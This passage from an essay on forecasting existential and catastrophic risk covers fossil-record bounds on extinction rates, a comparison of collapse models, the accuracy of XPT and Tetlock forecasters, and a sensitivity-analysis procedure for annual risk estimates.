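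The paper rejects this model as too rigid, citing signs of modern behaviour in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is good evidence that cultural development did not follow a fixed timetable, although art and advanced tools are only loosely related to the ability to date fossils.

Evidence from other species and from geology is less vulnerable to observer selection. The typical human-like species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. Eighteen mass extinctions occurred in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. One estimate puts large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years. If each of them caused extinction, that rate would be about five times the 1 in 87,000 bound. But humans survived the largest eruption of the past two million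 years, about 74,000 years ago, and most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at that time.

None of this limits the risk from new technology. The method bounds the average rate over the whole record, and a recent rise hardly changes that average. A 10 percent chance of surviving 200,000 years corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 2.3. If all of that hazard had fallen in the 81 years since 1945, it would have been 2.8 percent a year. For a danger that began in 1945, the long record therefore gives nearly the same upper limit on the annual rate as the 81-year record alone.

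Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a similar warning. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most conservative bound. Human activity can also increase natural dangers, as air travel does with disease. For a natural disease to carry a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would have to multiply the risk by at least 14.

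### One question under several models

Even with plentiful data, forecasters must choose a model. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a power law. Extending the fitted line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years, a result titotal warns against taking seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. Over those seven, changing the exponent by 0.5 changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000, and the study's exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over time.

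Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) measured how much the choice of model matters for a question that is ill-posed by design, the chance that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years. The comparison uses three structures:

- a time of perils, in which a dangerous period may end
- a Markov chain with several competing routes to collapse
- a causal model in which the hazard depends on how capability and governance develop

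All three start from a joint distribution in which the rates can rise and fall together. The natural rate comes from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound. Sepulveda-Jimenez then updated the distribution on the XPT's forecasts of extinction by 2100, using a method that pulls different groups' estimates partway towards one another.

The median chance of collapse ranged from about 1 percent, in a "post-alignment" case, to about 49 percent, in a version of the causal model. Those figures equal constant rates of about 0.001 and 0.067 percent a year. The differences between model structures were larger than the uncertainty within any one of them. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single quoted figure mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions about the shape of the hazard.

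The forecasts hardly changed the model's starting beliefs, because the forecasts are about extinction and the model is about collapse. A 1 percent risk of extinction implies a 10 percent risk of collapse if one collapse in ten leads to extinction, but only 2 percent if one in two does. The surveys don't indicate which ratio is right, so a model that doesn't fix the ratio can fit the forecasts by adjusting the ratio instead of its collapse rates. The computation passed the usual convergence tests, which show that the software solved the model correctly but not that the model is realistic.

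The comparison is good evidence that structure matters, but if the post-alignment case assumes AI has been successfully aligned, part of the range from 1 to 49 percent reflects a different scenario rather than a different model of the same one. The choice of forecasters can also matter nearly as much as structure. According to survey results that titotal quotes, the XPT's superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and its experts put it at 6 percent. Extended at a constant rate, these become 12 and 55 percent over 1,000 years. Drawing the groups together reduces that disagreement, which may be one reason structure matters most in the comparison.

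### How accurate forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 169 participants on those questions and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

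According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such simple rules, but the rules would score badly if a catastrophe occurred.

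Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if they are independent, but by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 if they all reflect the single surprise that models improved faster than expected. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

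The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. This is weak evidence that no link exists, since the participants' scores were close together and covered only three years. The dispute remains open, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument in the tournament barely changed either side's views.

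Evidence on forecasts beyond ten years is scarce. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasting exercises to score and learned little from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with.

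The best evidence since then is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change. The paper used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

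| 25-year forecasts | Experts | Non-experts | Rule that gives every case the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The rule used the rate at which changes actually occurred, so it had the benefit of hindsight. Experts on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. This shows skill at a long horizon, but the evidence comes from 15 experts and only three countries that changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Experts on borders had no advantage over other forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the result may not extend to fast-changing technology.

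Tetlock and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the constant-rate formula. Most people who gave at least 10 percent for the first five years gave lower figures for 10 and 25 years than the formula implies. The researchers suggest that people stayed too close to their first number, or that the formula is wrong because the risk changes over time. Uncertainty about a fixed rate would also lower the longer-term figures, so they need not be a mistake.

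The 1997 experts estimated, on average, a 5 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 10 years and a 40 percent chance within 100. Extending the 10-year figure to 100 years at a constant rate also gives 40 percent. Non-experts gave a much higher 10-year estimate, 13 percent, but a similar 100-year estimate, 42 percent. Extending their 10-year figure the same way gives 75 percent.

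The experts scored better on nuclear war up to 2022 because they gave it a lower probability and it did not happen. That does not prove they were right about the risk. If the true rate had been 5 percent a year, there would still have been a 28 percent chance of 25 years without nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a single run of history cannot reveal the true rate, and that the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts if a war had happened early.

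They therefore recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophic events. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.81 for a forecast of 10 percent and 0.998 for one of 0.1 percent, which is less than a quarter higher. The logarithmic penalties are 2.3 and 6.9, so a forecaster who dismissed the danger receives three times the penalty. But the logarithmic score helps to compare forecasters only after a catastrophe.

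### A checking procedure

A forecaster should recalculate the projection under several models, since neither the record nor the forecasters' past accuracy is enough to choose one. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which simulates collapse and recovery over 1,000 years, offers a precedent. For seven scenarios in which civilisation collapses, it varies each factor that people could control from a low to a high plausible value while holding the others fixed. In one scenario, the rate of outside hazards matters most because these hazards cause more collapses than resource depletion does.

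The same method works for an annual estimate of catastrophic risk. The example below starts with a known risk of 1 percent a year, independent from year to year, over 100 years, then changes one assumption at a time. The first year's risk stays at 1 percent except in the clustered case, where 1 percent is the long-run rate of events and the century begins after a quiet period.

| Assumption changed | Version | Total risk |
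|---|---|---|
| None | Known 1% a year for 100 years | 63% |
| Rate distribution | Beta(1, 99) | 50% |
| Rate distribution | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 22% |
| Clustering | Each event triggers half another on average | 39% |
| Regime | 2% chance a year of a lasting change to 0.2% | 40% |
| Regime | 2% chance a year of a lasting change to 5% | 91% |
| End date | 50 years | 39% |
| End date | 200 years | 87% |

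The total risk ranges from 22 to 91 percent and depends most on the next regime. Cumulative hazards are safer to compare than percentages, which bunch together near 100. When the regime varies, the highest cumulative hazard is 4.7 times the lowest. The ratio is 4.1 for the rate distribution, 4 for the end date and 2 for clustering.

This ranking depends on how far the forecaster varies each assumption. If the next regime could be at most twice as safe or twice as dangerous, the total would range from 51 to 78 percent, and the rate distribution would matter most. The forecaster should therefore publish the values tried and the reason for each.

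Changing one assumption at a time can also miss interactions between assumptions. Extending the horizon from 100 to 200 years adds 23 percentage points if the rate is known, but only 5 if it follows Beta(0.1, 9.9). After the first round, it is worth varying the most influential assumptions together.

For AI, the forecaster should also replace the constant rate with one that rises with capability, and test whether the danger ends after the transition. In Gan's scenario, using a rising rate increases the 18-month risk from 8 to 75 percent, more than any change in the table above.

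A short report of the example would give the 100-year risk as 63 percent with a constant rate, 22 to 50 percent with an uncertain rate, 39 percent with clustering, and 40 to 91 percent with a change of regime. It would identify the hazard in the next regime as the most important assumption. It would give the 50-year and 200-year results separately because they estimate different quantities.
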